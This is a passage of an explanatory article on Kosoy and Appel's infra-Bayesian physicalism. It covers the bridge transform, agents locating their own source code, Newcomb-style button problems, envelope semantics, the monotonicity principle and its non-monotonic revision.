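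Suppose the lamp shows P's output, P outputs 1 and the lamp is lit. If α were {0, 1}, replacing 1 with 0 would produce the pair (0, lit), which Θ excludes. So α must be {1}, which means the world is running P. If the lamp is always dark, the same replacement produces (0, dark), which Θ allows, so α can be {0, 1}. But α = {1} also meets the condition, because χ deletes the triple once 0 replaces 1. The agent can therefore be certain that the world is running a program, but it can never be certain that the world isn't running one.

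Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because a more detailed description of the world may reveal more computations. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the lamp shows P's output or the opposite. If Φ describes only the lamp, the lamp has a 50 per cent chance of being lit whatever P outputs, so the world may not be running P. If Φ also includes the coin, the state determines P's output, so the world is running P.

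The transform also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the lamp is always dark and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2. If α were certainly {0, 1}, replacing 1 with 0 would give output 0 a probability of 1, but the agent's belief allows only 1/2. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform more or less treats all programs as always running.

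### Finding the agent in the world

The list of programs also includes the agent's source code G, which takes a history as input and returns an action. Suppose G chooses which hand to raise after seeing a red room. If the physical state depends on that choice, the world runs G with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

A hypothesis in which the world never runs G has almost no influence on the agent's decisions, because nothing in that world depends on them. The agent therefore favours theories that explain its existence, as the theory of evolution does for people. An agent with ordinary hypotheses takes its existence for granted, so its hypotheses don't need to explain it.

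In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies of a program doesn't matter. The world either runs a program on a given input or it doesn't, possibly with some probability in between. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that two servers running the same program may seem to be two copies, but it is unclear how many copies there are when a single server computes every byte twice to guard against errors. A copy that sees a red room and a copy that sees a green one are still different, because their inputs differ.

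To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the tables in which G follows that policy. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, one entry in the table determines both twins' choices, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. In Newcomb's problem, if Omega fills the second box exactly when G outputs "one box", the belief contains no world in which Omega is wrong, so the agent doesn't need the unlimited-reward device to exclude such a world. The world also counts as running G under the definition above, even if Omega worked out the answer by proof.

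The TRL agent in the agent-simulates-predictor problem took both boxes because its hypothesis didn't connect Omega's program Q to its own policy. In the physicalist theory, Q and G have entries in the same table, and a hypothesis can require the entries to agree.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, an experience that occurs only in Omega's simulation of the agent still counts as real. Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's reward by its best-off copy, so a complete simulation of a pleasant life is worth as much to the agent as living it. They leave such cases to later work and suggest that a less selfish agent could count only copies outside simulations.

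### Memories and the two buttons

Someone could run G with false memories. If the agent's choice of policy also determined what G does in that case, the agent couldn't rely on its memory, and so couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a policy determine G's action after a given history only if the world has run G at every earlier step, G really chose the actions in that history, and the answers it records from the attached computer are correct. They call this definition tentative.

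*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes these agents as using functional decision theory, and in many problems they choose as an updateless agent would. For example, they take one box in the repeated full-box version of transparent Newcomb. The definition suggests that this is because a history ending with a full box contains only earlier actions that the agent really took, even if the box has never been full. The policy therefore determines what G would do next, and a policy of taking one box makes Omega fill the box.

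Kosoy gives another problem in which the agent can differ from an updateless one. The agent first presses button A or button B, then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the second box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent is not allowed to randomise.

An updateless agent plans to take one box in both cases and gets $1,000,000. Suppose a physicalist agent's policy is to press A. In a history where it presses B, G didn't choose that action, so the policy doesn't determine what G does afterwards. If the hypothesis leaves that open too, Murphy can choose a table in which G takes both boxes after B. Omega then leaves the second box empty, so the agent is guaranteed $1,000 if it takes both boxes but nothing if it takes one. Kosoy explains that the agent regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me".

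In a related problem, the agent always sees a red light before it chooses a button. Omega fills the box if, had the light been green, the agent would have taken only one box after choosing at least one of the buttons. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, which earns $1,001,000. A physicalist agent may take both boxes after either color. If it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, so it would have no reason to act on what they imply about Omega.

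If a policy determined G's output on every possible history, the agent could get the million in the button problem. But it would also have to consider histories made of false memories, which Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid. They have not proved that their compromise lets the agent learn well.

### What the agent's computer has to do

The theory connects the attached computer to the table by specifying which actions are commands to run a program and which observations are the results. Kosoy calls this specification envelope semantics. For example, if an action means "run P" and the next observation means "the output is 1", that history is consistent only with tables in which P outputs 1.

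Kosoy argues that a description of an agent must include its envelope semantics as well as its source code, because its policy includes commands to the envelope. To identify such an agent in the physical world, one must find that the world runs both G and the computations that the agent appears to run on its envelope. Every table in α must therefore be consistent with the results in the agent's history.

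She warns that this condition may be too weak, because it doesn't seem to require the computations to cause the agent's observations. Suppose a broken envelope displays 1 whatever the agent asks, and a machine in another city happens to run P and gets 1. The condition then holds, because the world has run P and the agent has seen the right answer, even though the agent's computer didn't run P.

Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of intelligence for physicalist agents. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent scores 10 bits. Kosoy suggests the measure may need a penalty for complicated envelope semantics.

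To check the theory, Kosoy and Appel translated the ordinary model of an agent with a computer into physicalist terms. They proved that every policy of a selfish agent has the same value in both models if the environment responds only to the agent's actions and the other programs' outputs are independent of the agent's policy. Omega's program Q violates the second assumption. So does a copy of G on the envelope, because a physicalist agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.

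A TRL agent might also discover physicalism without its designers building it in. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent may be able to run short versions of its own source code on the envelope and use them to formulate physicalist hypotheses. AIXI can't do this because it has no finite source code to look for.

### Wanting fewer computations

A physicalist agent's reward depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips, for instance, wants the world to run a model of physics that contains many paperclips. This gives all agents a common basis for their goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that agents with different observations normally lack one. However, the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one, and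 Kosoy agreed that the agent's goals don't really distinguish between them.

It is also unclear whether there is an objective fact about which programs the world runs. If a hypothesis includes the fact that P outputs 1, every table it allows gives P that output, so P counts as running just because the agent is certain of the answer. Kosoy and Appel partly reply that an agent that has learned this fact is part of the physical world, so the state of the world then contains the fact. They would like a theorem showing that physicalist agents come to agree on such facts.

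The most controversial feature of the theory is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's reward can never fall because the world runs more programs. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. If R is its reward, then

R(neither) ≤ R(red) ≤ R(both) and R(neither) ≤ R(green) ≤ R(both).

The principle follows from the asymmetry in the bridge transform. Suppose the agent wants the world not to run P. Even if the lamp is always dark, α = {1} remains possible, so in the worst case the world runs P whatever the agent does. The agent's dislike of P therefore doesn't affect its choices.

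Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent. For any agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of suffering is never bad. The agent also has no time discount in the usual sense, because a program that runs late counts as much as one that runs early. Kosoy notes that two physicalist agents can't play a zero-sum game such as matching pennies. Neither agent's reward can fall when more programs run, so if one reward is the negative of the other, both must be constant.

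People seem to have preferences that the principle forbids, since they can imagine lives worse than no life at all. Kosoy and Appel think the most likely explanation is that people are not perfect physicalists, but they also consider that the theory may be wrong or that one should accept its odd consequences. They also suggest that an agent may prefer death to a terrible life because it can never rule out an afterlife.

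*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem affects infra-Bayesian agents more widely. It assumes that the harm of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. An agent that expects the worst supposes that unobserved places, such as the insides of quarks, already contain vast numbers of tortured copies. If the harm grows with the square root of the number of copies, going from a trillion to a trillion and one adds only 0.0000005 times the harm of the first. The agent would therefore create and torture a person so that a child could have an ice cream, because in the worst case no hidden copies of the child are already enjoying one.

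Kosoy replies that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. This answers the general objection, since an infra-Bayesian agent can have hypotheses that rule out hidden copies. The objection still applies to the original physicalist theory, which allows such copies by design. Kosoy conjectures that this design is important for learning, but says it is still unknown whether it is necessary.

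### A version without the restriction

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by replacing the bridge transform with a conservative bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which α is as large as the original conditions allow. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. If the lamp is always dark, then α can only be {0, 1}, so an agent that dislikes P can conclude that the world isn't running P.

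According to Kosoy, the new version roughly requires two things of a hypothesis. If P's output determines whether the world runs Q, the world must run P as well, and if two programs are logically equivalent, the world must run both or neither. A world that runs the fast program from the earlier TRL example therefore also counts as running the slow one, and a predictor that uses a faster equivalent of G counts as running the agent.

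The new version has a drawback, as the lamp with the coin shows. From a description of the lamp alone, the agent concludes that the world isn't running P, but a description that includes the coin shows that it is. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 but expected this conflict between descriptions to make learning harder. Kosoy finds the new version more natural, but still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running and can't confidently learn that it isn't. The agent may now prefer a program not to run, but it can learn to satisfy that preference only to a limited extent.

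Other work applies the theory to quantum mechanics. In the interpretation Kosoy sketched for Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis leaves the correlations between quantities open. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is that the world runs as few programs as possible. She believes this reproduces the standard predictions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops an interpretation with examples and theorems, and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

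### Learning and computing with the theory

Kosoy and Appel proved no regret bounds for physicalist agents, but Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be provable. If an agent can, without loss, run an experiment that reveals which world it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold if it can, without loss, run a program to learn its output. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems but had found no new faults in it.

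The definitions can be applied directly only to the smallest examples. Ten programs with one-bit outputs have 1,024 possible tables, which form about 10^308 subsets, and the second condition of the bridge transform must hold for about 10^3082 functions.

An efficient method would have to use special structure in the hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty depends on the agent's prior, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. She had preliminary results suggesting that, under some assumptions, infra-Bayesian versions of Markov decision processes can be about as easy to solve as ordinary ones, but she called the general question "very much open". Those results concern choosing a policy once the hypotheses are given. A physicalist agent also has to work out which programs the world is running under each hypothesis, and Kosoy and Appel left the computational complexity of the bridge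 transform for future research.
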